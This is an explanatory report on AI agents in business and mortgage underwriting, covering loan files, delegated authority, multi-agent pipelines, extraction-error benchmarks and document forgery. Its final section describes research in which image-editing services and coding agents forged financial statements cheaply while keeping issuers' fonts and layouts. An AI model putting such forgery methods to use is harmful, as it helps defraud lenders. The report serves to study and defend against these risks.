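# AI agents in credit underwriting: reading the loan file, validating the system and keeping human authority over the decision

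## How a loan is decided and what AI agents do in the process

In credit underwriting, a lender judges whether an applicant can and will repay a loan, and on what terms to lend. The lender reads the applicant's financial records, calculates what the applicant can afford, checks the result against its own rules and passes the case to someone with the authority to approve or refuse it. Lenders have long used statistical scores and automated rules for parts of this work, especially for credit cards and mortgages. More recently they have added AI agents. An agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write language. It carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and calculators. Agents now read bank statements and tax returns, calculate how much a borrower can repay and draft the credit memo, which sets out the case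 for or against the loan. Some also recommend a decision.

In business lending, a credit officer usually still has the authority to approve or refuse a loan, but increasingly starts from work that software has already done. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, describes AI tools that analyse a company's accounts and rate its risk before a banker makes the first call, often at banks that never added those tools to their credit policy. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft memos have often left their own rules unchanged.

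### From application to notice

A hypothetical bakery asks a bank for a loan to replace its ovens. It generates $54,000 a year in cash available for debt payments. With the new loan, it would owe $45,000 a year in principal and interest.

The loan file contains the owner's application, bank statements and tax returns, along with records the bank adds, such as a credit report. Under US safety-and-soundness guidelines, the file should identify the loan's purpose and the source of repayment, and include an assessment of whether the borrower can repay on time. Before committing to the loan, the bank should also consider the borrower's overall finances, any guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not), the value of any collateral, and the borrower's character and willingness to repay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, reproduces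 these guidelines in a 2026 lending booklet for its examiners.

The next step, extraction, turns the documents into the figures and facts that the decision will use. The $54,000 probably doesn't appear on any single page. An analyst or a piece of software starts with the profit on the tax return, adds back interest and depreciation (an expense that uses no cash), and subtracts what the owner draws to live on. Verification is a separate step, needed because a figure extracted correctly from a false document is still false. Someone compares the tax return with bank deposits or confirms with a third party that the records are real.

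From these figures the bank calculates its ratios. For a small business the central one is usually the debt service coverage ratio, the yearly cash flow available for debt payments divided by the yearly payments due:

$54,000 ÷ $45,000 = 1.20

The bakery has $1.20 for every dollar it would have to pay. The bank in this example requires at least $1.25, as a cushion against a bad year. To meet that minimum, the bakery would need $56,250 of cash flow, $2,250 more than it has, or payments of no more than $43,200. The OCC lists inadequate debt service coverage among the structural weaknesses a loan can have. It also cautions examiners that one such weakness does not necessarily make a loan bad, and that they should weigh it against the borrower's overall strength.

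The bank also obtains a credit score, which uses past borrowing to estimate how likely the owner or the business is to fall behind on payments. It then applies its policy rules, one of which the bakery fails. Rules that test one number at a time can miss the combined risk of several borderline figures, which the OCC discusses as risk layering. Its example is a car loan with a credit score just above the bank's minimum and a loan amount just below the maximum share of the car's value. Both figures pass, yet the loan is riskier than one with only a single figure near the limit.

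Next, an analyst or a system writes the recommendation. For the bakery, it might be to refuse, to lend over a longer term so that payments fall below $43,200, or to lend at 1.20 as an exception to policy. Someone with lending authority then decides. If they approve the loan, the bank closes it and pays out the money. If they refuse, a US lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. The bakery's reason would be that its cash flow is too low for the loan payments.

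### Delegated authority

Every bank delegates some loan decisions to people below its board. Its policy sets the largest loan each person may decide without higher approval, either as a dollar amount or as a percentage of the bank's capital. The policy also names who may change a loan's terms and who may grant exceptions.

The OCC describes several ways to assign loan approval authority and recommends none in particular. Giving authority to one officer is fast and makes it clear who is accountable for the loan, but the bank then depends on that officer's ethics, knowledge and experience. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but it is slower and can leave no individual accountable. Many banks use joint or laddered authority, where the required level of approval rises with the size of the loan, its risk rating, the borrower's history and any departure from policy. The board generally reviews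 commercial loans large enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaults. When examiners review a decision, they check whether the analysis in the file could support an informed decision and whether the approver had sufficient authority under the bank's limits.

Who can approve a loan therefore depends on more than its size. The bakery's loan may fall well within a junior officer's dollar limit, and that officer could have approved it alone at a ratio of 1.25. At 1.20 the loan needs an exception and may have to go up a level on the approval ladder.

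Software that approves loans also works under delegated authority. The OCC expects the criteria for automatic approval to follow the bank's written guidelines, and expects managers at the appropriate level to have approved those criteria. An automatic approval therefore rests on the authority of those managers, who exercised it in advance for every applicant who would meet the criteria.

### How far automation has already gone

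Consumer loans are numerous and alike, so statistical methods suit them. Commercial loans differ more from one another, and a single one can be large enough to hurt the bank. The OCC finds that automated underwriting is therefore most common in retail lending, though banks also use it for small-business loans. In retail, the software produces one of four results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve or a recommendation to refuse. It approves or refuses most unsecured loans automatically. Recommendations generally go to an employee, who underwrites the loan by hand.

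Upstart (2026), a US company whose software serves more than 100 banks and credit unions, claims that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were "fully automated", meaning that they required no human involvement by Upstart itself. For personal loans, this covers everything from the first rate request to funding. For car loans and home-equity lines, it covers the process only up to approval, partly because some jurisdictions require a person to act before the money moves. In its third-quarter release, Upstart (2026) counted 574,089 loans and again put the fully automated share at more than 90%. These percentages measure automation and are not evidence that LLM agents make the decisions.

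Mortgage lending is automated differently: software makes a recommendation and the lender decides. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, runs a system called Desktop Underwriter. The lender enters the loan data, and the system assesses the borrower's equity, credit history, reserves and income together, so that a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. It then returns a recommendation. Two systems of this type handle most automated US mortgage decisions. Under Fannie Mae's *General Information on DU* (2021), the lender must still confirm that the data are accurate, use its own judgment, and approve or decline the application itself. For example, if the credit report shows a foreclosure that the system failed to detect, the lender must still deal with it.

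According to Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019), a bad result means the loan is riskier than Fannie Mae accepts through the system, if the data were correct. The lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae by that route, but the result is not an instruction to refuse the borrower. The system also prints "potential red flag" messages about inconsistencies in the file. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the absence of such a message does not relieve the lender of any responsibility.

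Small-business lending falls between the two. Hours of analysis are expensive for such small loans, but a bakery's accounts differ from a florist's much more than one credit-card application differs from another. Lenders with good digital records have gone furthest in using AI. Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026) reports that State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, used AI and digital data to underwrite that amount in its 2026 fiscal year, in loans of up to 50 million rupees each. The bank feeds tax filings, account data and credit-bureau scores into what it calls a business rule engine. It also claims lower delinquency on these loans, which could be because the engine works well or because borrowers with clean digital records are more likely to repay.

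### Scorecards, rules engines, LLMs and agents

People in the industry call nearly all of this "AI", which hides differences that matter later. Suppose the bakery's application reaches five kinds of software.

A scorecard gives points for each characteristic of the applicant, such as years in business or past late payments, and adds them up. Statisticians set the points using the records of earlier borrowers, so that the total corresponds to an estimated chance of default. Someone must also set a cut-off before the bakery's score can be used to decide on its loan.

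A rules engine applies conditions that people wrote, such as "If the debt service coverage ratio is below 1.25, refer to an officer." The engine doesn't estimate anything, and anyone can see from the rule why it sent the bakery to an officer.

An automated underwriting system (Desktop Underwriter is the best known) combines scores and rules for one kind of loan and returns a recommendation for the whole application. Like the scorecard and the rules engine, it needs structured data, so it can do little with a letter from the bakery's accountant.

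An LLM can summarise the letter, pull figures from a scanned tax return or draft a paragraph on the bakery's prospects. But it produces text, and that text may differ between two runs on the same file.

An agent puts an LLM to work inside a larger arrangement. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, lists what the arrangement adds: the system breaks a goal into tasks, calls outside tools and data, keeps track of where it is between steps and revises its plan partly by itself. For the bakery, an agent might open the tax return, notice that a page is missing, request it, pass the figures to a calculator and query the rules engine. So the older software often survives inside the newer, as a tool that the agent calls. Legal 500 points out that one vendor's platform may combine predictive, generative and agentic tools, each with its own legal risks. (Which of them count as a "model"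 under US guidance is a question of definition that supervisors have settled in their own way.)

### What one agent passes to the next

Developers often divide the work among several agents. Han illustrates this with a pipeline of three. A retrieval agent collects the raw data and passes on a condensed profile of the applicant. A risk agent reads the profile and passes on a risk assessment. A decider agent reads the assessment and issues the decision. Han calls each transfer a "handoff" and uses "orchestration" for the design that fixes which agents act, in what order, and what each receives. Changing the orchestration may change the lending decisions, even with the same LLM.

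Important information can be lost in the handoffs. Suppose the bakery's file includes a letter explaining that roadworks closed the shop for six weeks last year. The retrieval agent mentions the letter in its profile, but the risk agent condenses the profile to "coverage 1.20, below minimum, otherwise sound". The decider then has no way to judge whether the bakery deserves an exception, because the summary omits the only fact that supports one.

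Han states the general point as an inequality. Let C be the original case, S₁ the first agent's output and Y the final decision, and let I stand for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Then

I(C;Y) ≤ (η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N) × I(C;S₁)

where N is the number of stages and each η, a number no greater than 1, caps the share of information that can survive a later stage. With two later stages at 0.8 each, the decision can carry at most 64% of what the first output contained about the case. Nothing downstream can restore the rest. The result holds for a strict chain, where each agent sees only what the previous one handed over. A decider that can reopen the original file escapes it. Nor is every loss a fault, since a yes or no has to discard most of a loan file; Han's concern is with distinctions that matter to the decision and that nobody kept a record of.

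Other designs add agents that check the work. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes a design with three layers. The first reads company reports, calculates metrics and drafts text. The second tests each step for completeness, logic and compliance with policy, and the third compiles the draft for a credit officer to validate. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype in which a risk team of agents looks for red flags and debt burden, a separate agent looks for profitability and mitigating factors, and a final layer weighs the two assessments.

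The test used 200 cases from a German credit dataset. With GPT-4o, one agent doing every task classified 42.5% of applicants correctly, and the full team classified 51% correctly. With o3-mini, the figures were 45.5% and 53.5%. A mixture of both models reached 60%. The gains suggest that dividing the work helps, although with 200 cases a gap of eight points could partly be luck. Both models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would score.

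### Four levels of authority

How an agent works and what a bank allows it to do are separate choices. Han distinguishes four levels of authority, and the middle column of the table below gives his entries for lending.

| Level | What the agent may do | In the bakery's case |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Assembles the file and reports a ratio of 1.20 |
| Recommend | Recommend terms | Proposes refusal, or a longer term with lower payments |
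| Act with approval | Issue approved terms | Sends the offer once an officer has approved it |
| Act autonomously | Approve, deny or price | Refuses the loan, with no person involved |

The same software can be used at any of these levels. Han argues that the bank must keep more evidence as the level rises. If an agent only summarises the file, a person makes the decision and can account for it. If the agent may refuse the bakery a loan, the bank must be able to explain and defend that refusal from the agent's own records.

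The levels describe what an agent is permitted to do, but its influence can extend further. An agent that only assists still chooses which facts appear on the first page of the memo. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks should settle the limits of delegation together with the consequences of an error and who can intervene. A bank may well choose different levels for different loans. McKinsey proposes instant decisions by agents for simple, low-risk cases, partial automation for moderate ones, and mostly manual work for the most complex.

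### What lenders report using

The published figures come from banks, vendors and consultants describing their own projects. Nearly all the figures measure time, and they rarely cover how often a draft contained a wrong number or how the loans performed afterwards.

Most of the named projects in business lending use agents only to assist staff. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is giving agents to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers after a pilot with 150 employees, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents perform more than 70 tasks and write a first draft of the credit memo, which the bankers then question and refine. DBS says memos and related credit work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that time by at least 30%.

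McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, reports that one unnamed institution halved the time its financial-risk analyses take. A credit officer there must still review the draft, and edit it where needed, before it becomes final. Marcus Chromik, chief risk officer of Deutsche Bank, told McKinsey that agents help credit officers with drafting, and added that "it's early days".

Two smaller US banks claim larger time savings. First Internet Bank of Indiana claims that compliance reviews for government-backed small-business loans, which used to take eight to ten hours, take less than one with agents, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Customers Bank in Pennsylvania normally takes 30 to 60 days to close a commercial loan, and PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that it took seven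 days in a pilot. The pilot may well have included easier loans than the bank usually handles.

State Bank of India keeps its AI agents separate from the rule engine that underwrites its small-business loans. Mint reports that the bank is still piloting YonoG, an agentic assistant for corporate banking that collects and reads financial documents, enters data into the bank's loan systems and carries out risk analysis. Accounting advisers interviewed for *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) saw similar caution in how banks set reserves against bad loans. For that task, banks use AI to refresh credit scores, update collateral values and match terms across loan documents, but people decide the size of the reserve.

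## Errors in reading bank statements and other financial records

The figures in a credit memo come from records such as bank statements, tax returns and payslips, and a misread entry carries through to every later step. To read these records correctly, the software must do three things. It must reproduce the digits, decimal point, minus sign and unit of each entry exactly. It must identify what the entry is, for instance whether a deposit is income or borrowed money. It must also check that its readings agree across documents and report any conflict.

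Software can misread the characters on a bank statement, for example by recording a $6,000 deposit to the bakery's account as $8,000. It can also get the amount right but count the deposit as sales when the owner moved the money from savings. Even if it interprets every entry correctly, it may not compare the statement with the application, and so miss a $300 monthly payment to a lender that the application omits. Those payments would add $3,600 a year to the bakery's $45,000 in debt payments, lowering its debt service coverage ratio from 1.20 to 1.11.

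A missing page is an awkward case, since every character that the software did read may be right. It belongs with the character errors, because the reading lacks characters that the record contains. Disagreement between documents is not always an error, either. A tax return may count a sale when the bakery sends the invoice, while the bank statement shows it when the customer pays. Software that forces the two to match has made a mistake. (Whether the records are genuine is a separate question.)

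### Misread digits, missing pages and invented values

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image of a page into text. Vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images as input, can also read the page and can return only the fields the lender asked for.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems of both kinds on 859 pages of real financial documents, in which annotators had marked 9,481 facts. A fact counted as correct only if the system preserved its sign, decimal point and unit. Accountants write minus 1,200 as "(1,200)", for example, so returning 1,200 was an error. Accuracy ranged from 65.68% to 97.23%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. GPT-5 scored 81.65% overall but 66.83% on numbers.

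Conventional OCR scores can hide errors in currency symbols and units because they measure how much of the extracted text matches the page. One system, MinerU2.5, scored 95.71% on word overlap but got only 54.05% of currency symbols and units right. If the software reads an amount in thousands as plain dollars, the amount is wrong by a factor of a thousand, even though nearly all the text around it matches.

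Financial experts also reviewed 306 page readings from six of the systems. The best of the six got at least one important fact wrong on 15.7% of pages, and the worst on 74.5%. The systems had the most trouble with pages that mix text and tables. Most of the 859 pages in the full set came from legal documents such as credit agreements, and only 11 were tax forms, so the percentages are a rough guide at best to how the systems would read a small business's loan file.

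Payslips and company accounts are closer to what a lender handles. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, used 120 real scans from customer checks at OCBC, a Singapore bank. Their best system cleaned up the images, ran OCR, searched the text for the relevant pages and passed only those pages to a small vision-language model. It got 96.92% of payslip fields right and 83.95% of the fields in financial statements. When the same model received whole documents, the figures were 88.72% and 43.92%. (The paper counts 31 payslips in one place and 39 in another; the percentages fit 39.)

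Most of the improvement on financial statements came from finding the right page. A payslip has one to three pages, but a financial statement can have more than fifty, with the company's net profit on only one or two of them. Without the page search, accuracy on financial statements dropped to 51.85%. Some of the remaining errors came from scans so poor that the search never found the page. Others occurred because companies use different words for the same item, or because an Indonesian company may report in either thousands or millions of rupiah.

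*AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on bank statements in the layouts of six Malaysian banks. Its method, which matches pages to templates, read the account holder, account number and other identifying fields perfectly. It scored 98.08% on the transaction tables, where the software has to handle merged cells and page breaks. That score measures how similar the extracted text is to the true text, not the share of amounts read correctly, so "1,350" in place of "1,850" still counts as mostly right. The team works for AI Lens, a Malaysian technology company, and was testing its own product's approach.

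Vision-language models can also invent values. They predict text partly from the image and partly from what usually appears in such documents, so when part of the page is illegible, they may fill it with a plausible value, which is harder to notice than a garbled one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents whose title refers to the character error rate, argues that tests on clean modern pages may partly reward models for predicting likely text rather than reading the page accurately. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) gives the example of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can report values that a damaged image does not contain.

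Training, as well as bad scans, can cause a model to misread records. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a small model on synthetic bank cheques that all carried dates in 2024. When they gave it 400 cheques of an unfamiliar design, it returned the date "06/05/2024" for every one.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) scores omitted values separately from invented ones. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced a valid output when asked to complete a 369-field form from company filings. Long answers caused more trouble than long documents. Credit agreements of 100 to 250 pages, with only 13 fields to find, had the highest pass rate. A year of bank statements needs a long answer because the software has to return every transaction. Valid outputs can also contain errors. In one subject area, 90% of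 outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their content was 12.5%. The researchers work for Contextual AI, an AI vendor, and both the models and their limits on output length have changed since the test.

### How small error rates compound

A lender needs the whole file to be right, and a file has many fields. If software reads each of n fields correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the file is

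1 − pⁿ

For 40 fields at 99% accuracy, that is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

So about 33% of files would contain an error. At 95% accuracy per field, about 87% would.

Real errors are seldom independent. At 99% accuracy, a 40-field file averages 0.4 errors whether or not they are independent, but the share of files with errors depends on how the errors are distributed. If no file had more than one error, 40% of files would contain one. If every error came from a bad scan that spoiled all 40 fields in a file, only 1% of files would contain errors, but those files would be useless. Missing pages and poor scans tend to concentrate errors in a few files, so the 33% figure, which assumes independence, is an illustration and not a forecast.

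A model can score well on individual fields and still get most cheques wrong. In a test on 750 cheques, GPT-5 had to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from each one. It achieved an F1 score of 0.928, a measure that combines the share of returned values that were right with the share of true values that the system returned. But it got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques. If each field were right 92.8% of the time and errors were independent, the figure would be about 74%. The way F1 is calculated probably explains part of the gap. Patel and colleagues found that commercial models often returned every string on the cheque that looked like a date. Returning a wrong date alongside the right one still earns partial credit in F1, but the cheque is counted as wrong. After training on about 3,000 similar cheques, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got all four fields right on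 88.9% of the test cheques.

Where an error falls matters more than the number of errors. A wrong digit in the bakery's phone number doesn't affect the loan decision, but any mistake that adds $2,250 to its yearly cash flow is enough to lift its ratio of cash flow to debt payments to the bank's minimum of 1.25.

### Correct digits, wrong meaning

Suppose an agent estimates the bakery's sales from twelve months of deposits, and one of them is a $6,000 transfer from the owner's savings. The agent counts it as sales. The bakery's costs stay the same, so the whole amount goes into cash flow:

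($54,000 + $6,000) ÷ $45,000 = 1.33

The correct ratio is 1.20. The misread deposit raises the bakery's ratio above the minimum and turns a refusal into an approval, even though the software got every digit right. If an agent had only two months of statements and multiplied by six to estimate annual figures, misreading a transfer of just $1,000 would produce the same error.

A model needs detailed instructions to find the right figure in a financial record. The OCBC system's instructions for finding a company's dividend exclude dividends that the company declared but has not paid, dividends it received from others, amounts per share and stock dividends. Any of these may appear near the word "dividend", so a model can copy a figure accurately and still give the wrong answer.

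### MortarBench

In *MortarBench* (June 2026), Toles, Lu and colleagues tested this kind of judgment on mortgage applications. They gave seven LLMs a bank statement and an applicant's profile, then asked questions that loan officers had put to a chatbot already in use. Some questions need a yes or no answer, such as whether the payroll deposits match the employers the applicant listed. Others need a list of transactions or accounts, such as the deposits that count as large.

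The statements in the test are structured data, with each transaction's date, description and amount in labelled fields, so the test excludes errors from misreading characters. A lender working from scanned paper would also face those errors.

Real statements are private, so the team took 300 from a medium-sized loan company and kept only summary statistics, such as how often payroll deposits or cryptocurrency purchases occur and how large they are on average. It used these to generate synthetic 60-day statements with about 34 transactions each, and tagged every transaction by type. For each of 47 questions, the team wrote a function that edits the documents until a chosen answer is true. If the answer should be three "buy now, pay later" payments, the function adds or removes payments until there are three, and updates the debts in the profile to match. Each question has four cases, for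 a total of 188. The right answer is "yes" in half of the yes/no cases and an empty list in half of the list cases.

This gives the researchers answers they can be sure of without exposing anyone's finances. That certainty depends on their tags, though, and experienced underwriters might tag a few entries differently.

| Model | Overall F1 | Yes/no | Transaction lists | Account lists | Lists with an extra transaction | Lists with a missing transaction | Overall F1 with confidence threshold |
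|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8 | 97.0 | 72.2 | 96.7 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 89.3 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 93.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 80.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.0 | 42.3 | 5.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1 | 36.3 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 48.7 | 1.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.2 | 42.3 | 54.8 | 66.9 | 54.0 | 11.0 | 59.8 |
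| Mistral Small 24B | 38.5 | 35.7 | 41.9 | 35.8 | 72.3 | 18.0 | 42.4 |

Scores are percentages, averaged over three trials. The extra and missing transaction columns give the share of transaction-list questions with at least one such error. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest F1, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest share of fully correct answers, at 78.0%. The differences among the top three are too small to be a basis for choosing a system, and stronger models have come out since.

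Three models score below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions, which suggests that gaps in financial knowledge aren't the only problem. The prompt told the models not to think out loud, which may have hurt some more than others.

#### Too many transactions rather than too few

When asked to list transactions, the models rarely missed one but often included one that did not belong. Gemini included at least one wrong transaction on 36.7% of these questions and never left one out. An extra entry in a list of large deposits leads to a needless query to the applicant, while an extra entry in a list of sales deposits overstates the applicant's sales, as with the bakery's $6,000.

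Some of the excess may come from the test's design. A second prompt converts each answer into transaction numbers, and it instructs the model to include additional matches if the pattern suggests there are more than those in the answer.

To see why the best model failed, the researchers read all 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on transaction lists. They found four main types of error:

- Transaction misclassification (12 cases): Gemini misjudged an entry from its description, for example by counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase.
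- Failed value matching (10 cases): it accepted figures that did not match, such as rent payments that added up to more than the profile stated.
- Missing domain knowledge (8 cases): it assumed, for instance, that every wire transfer is international.
- Misread instructions (4 cases): it listed a one-off housing payment as recurring, because it might happen again.

Two errors fit none of these categories. The team also let the models consult Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. The guide mostly covers procedure and has little information that would help determine whether a monthly payment to a roommate is rent.

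#### Errors that recur

If a model's errors were random, running it again or averaging over many borrowers would help. To test whether they were, the researchers made two sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time when it had got the first wrong, and 7.1% of the time when it had got the first right. The ratio of these rates is 10.7 for Gemini and ranged from 3.0 to 6.8 for the other models, whereas independent errors would give a ratio of 1.

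Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs in the model. The ratio alone does not prove this, because a hard question could produce errors on both of its versions even if the model guessed each time. But the errors clearly cluster on particular questions. A model that treats owners' transfers as sales will tend to do so for a florist as well as a bakery, and each of these errors makes the borrower look financially stronger than they are.

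#### A confidence threshold

The team changed the prompt to reduce the extra transactions. The model now lists every transaction that might be relevant, lists the assumptions needed to include each one, and rates each from 1 to 5. A transaction rated 5 should need no assumptions. Ordinary code then drops every transaction rated below the team's threshold of 5.

Gemini's F1 rose from 80.8% to 83.6%, the best result in the study. Five of the other six models also improved, but DeepSeek got worse. GPT-5.5's half-point gain could easily be chance, and the share of its lists with a missing transaction rose from 1.3% to 7.7%. A bank looking for undisclosed debts might prefer a lower threshold, since a missed loan costs it more than a false alarm.

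The threshold may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also lets the model write out its reasoning and drops the instruction to include additional matches. The team chose the value of 5 by trying several with Gemini, so Gemini's gain may be slightly overstated. Four of the nine authors work for Tidalwave, a mortgage-technology firm that helped fund the research.

#### English and non-English names

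The researchers also inserted deposits labelled "ACH CREDIT" followed by a name and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. ACH is the US network for transfers between bank accounts, so the name was the only part of the label that could suggest a foreign sender.

On average, the seven models labelled deposits with English personal names as foreign 15.7% of the time and those with non-English personal names 74.0% of the time. The rate was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude labelled all 120 deposits with names in those scripts as foreign. Writing the same names in Latin letters lowered the average rate to 52.9%. The gap between English and non-English names was even wider for companies. The threshold narrowed the gap for personal names from 58.3 percentage points to 33.1.

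Asking what *could* be foreign encourages broad answers, and the test used only ten names per language. However, the question was the same for English names, and three models never flagged one.

A second test used six questions unrelated to foreign money. It made little difference whether a payment came through a US service such as PayPal or a foreign one such as Alipay. When the label named an informal transfer system such as *hawala*, which many migrant workers use, Gemini included the payment 23.2 percentage points more often than it did for the foreign services, while Claude included it 7.1 points less often.

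### Checks, and what each one misses

The oldest way to check a bank statement is to confirm that the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals the closing balance. If the bakery starts a month with $8,200, takes in $31,500 and pays out $29,900, it should end with $9,800. If software reads one $1,850 deposit as $1,350, its total will be $500 short, which shows that there is an error. The same check usually exposes a missing page or a lost minus sign. Comparing each month's closing balance with the next month's opening balance can expose a missing month.

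Reconciliation does not reveal when an agent has recorded a $6,000 deposit from the owner's savings as sales, because the balances agree either way. It also misses two errors that cancel out, a unit error that scales every figure equally, and any mistake in a date or name.

Linking each figure to its place on the page guards against figures that the model made up. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system at OCBC that does this and tested it on invoices and advertising order forms. The system searches the OCR text for each value that the vision-language model returned. No match is strong evidence of an error, and several matches mean the value could have come from more than one place. The system also checks whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar documents.

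Linking each extracted figure to its place on the page misses many errors, because a wrong value can still appear on the page. On real invoices, 85.4% of the values Qwen3.6-27B returned had a match on the page, but only 51.7% were correct. At least a third of all its values were therefore on the invoice but wrong under the test's strict matching. They may have been the right kind of number from the wrong line, such as a subtotal in place of a total. Linking also misses omissions, because a transaction the software never returned has no figure to link.

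A second reader, whether another model or a person, helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, so asking the same model again is a poor substitute. Jin and colleagues ran each model five times per document and found that agreement between runs was a weak sign that a value was right, because many wrong values came back the same each time. Agreement with a different model was a better sign. Two models can still share an error, as in the name test, where four models from four companies gave the same answer on all the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names. People make different mistakes from models, provided they read the record itself and do not simply approve the model's version of it.

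A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has read a value correctly. The vision-language models' stated confidence scored between 0.55 and 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right values from wrong ones. Confidence ratings did improve results in *MortarBench*, but on a different kind of task. A model can often state that it had to assume something about a deposit, but it has less to go on when it misreads a digit, because the wrong digit is what it read.

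Combining all these signals in one score works much better. The OCBC system reached 0.91 or higher on the same measure. If up to 10% of the accepted values could be wrong, it could pass 49% to 72% of fields without human review, depending on the documents. Stated confidence alone could pass no more than 7%. But a 10% limit is too loose for a loan file, because at that error rate more than 98% of files with 40 fields would contain an error, assuming errors are independent. At a limit of 5%, the system could pass only 28.1% of the fields on real invoices, and a person would have to check the rest.

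To identify the bakery's transfer, the lender has to compare accounts. If the owner's savings statement shows $6,000 leaving the same day $6,000 reached the bakery, the deposit was not a sale. Ng and colleagues describe software that maps transfers between accounts this way, mainly to find money moving in circles. The software can only map accounts whose records it has, so if the savings statement is missing from the file, someone at the bank has to ask the owner where the money came from.

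## Forged documents and instructions hidden in them

Comparing the bakery's two accounts works only if both statements are genuine. Suppose the owner has edited the tax return to show yearly cash flow of $58,500 instead of $54,000. An agent can read every figure on it correctly and still calculate a ratio of 1.30 for a business whose true ratio is 1.20. Better extraction helps the agent read the page accurately, but it doesn't make the document authentic, which requires that it came from the issuer it names and that nobody has altered it since. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a forger who changes a single digit can make an automated pipeline act on false information and leave little visible trace.

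An authentic document can also mislead a lender. A company that exists only on paper can issue a payslip, and a dishonest accountant can sign a false letter. A real accountant may have prepared a draft tax return with real software, but the draft is not evidence of what the owner reported to the tax office. Most forgery tests look for signs of alteration, so they are unlikely to catch these documents.

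### Home-loan fraud in Australia

In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, had found a cluster of home loans obtained with false documents. The newspaper's later article, *CBA refers brokers, accountants to police over massive loan fraud* (2026), lists fake income statements made with the help of AI, draft tax returns and shell companies, and puts the possible total at A$1 billion. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, two whistleblowers had accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements. The bank reported itself to the police and the corporate regulator.

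On 19 August 2026 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crimes agency, announced that a review of ten banks had found coordinated mortgage fraud that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The Business Times' *Australian regulator finds mortgage fraud across major banks* reports inflated incomes, misrepresented employment and invented business activity, but nothing about AI. The evidence that AI was involved is weaker: the Australian Financial Review's reporting and the claim, in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud*, that some documents are "believed" to be AI-made.

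Many of the people implicated in these cases are professionals. Commonwealth Bank referred two brokers and several accountants to the police. National Australia Bank also referred several parties to the authorities over an alleged loan-fraud syndicate, and its investigation pointed to accountants (Brownlee, 2026, *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud*). People in those jobs could produce false paperwork long before generative AI. Commonwealth Bank's chief executive has since objected to blaming brokers and named technology and some groups of customers as part of the problem (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*).

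### Cheaper and better forgeries

AI has mainly reduced the skill and time that a forgery takes. In *AIForge-Doc* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues used commercial image-editing services to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. An edit took less than a second and cost about one US cent. The altered area was typically 0.9% of the page, and the new digits matched the surrounding print. The team rejected five of the seven tools it considered, mostly because they produced wrong or illegible text.

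AI agents can also edit a PDF directly, without turning it into an image. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents replace the name, address and account numbers in 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one of the researchers. The agents produced 134 forged files for three invented applicants, with the issuers' fonts and layouts intact.

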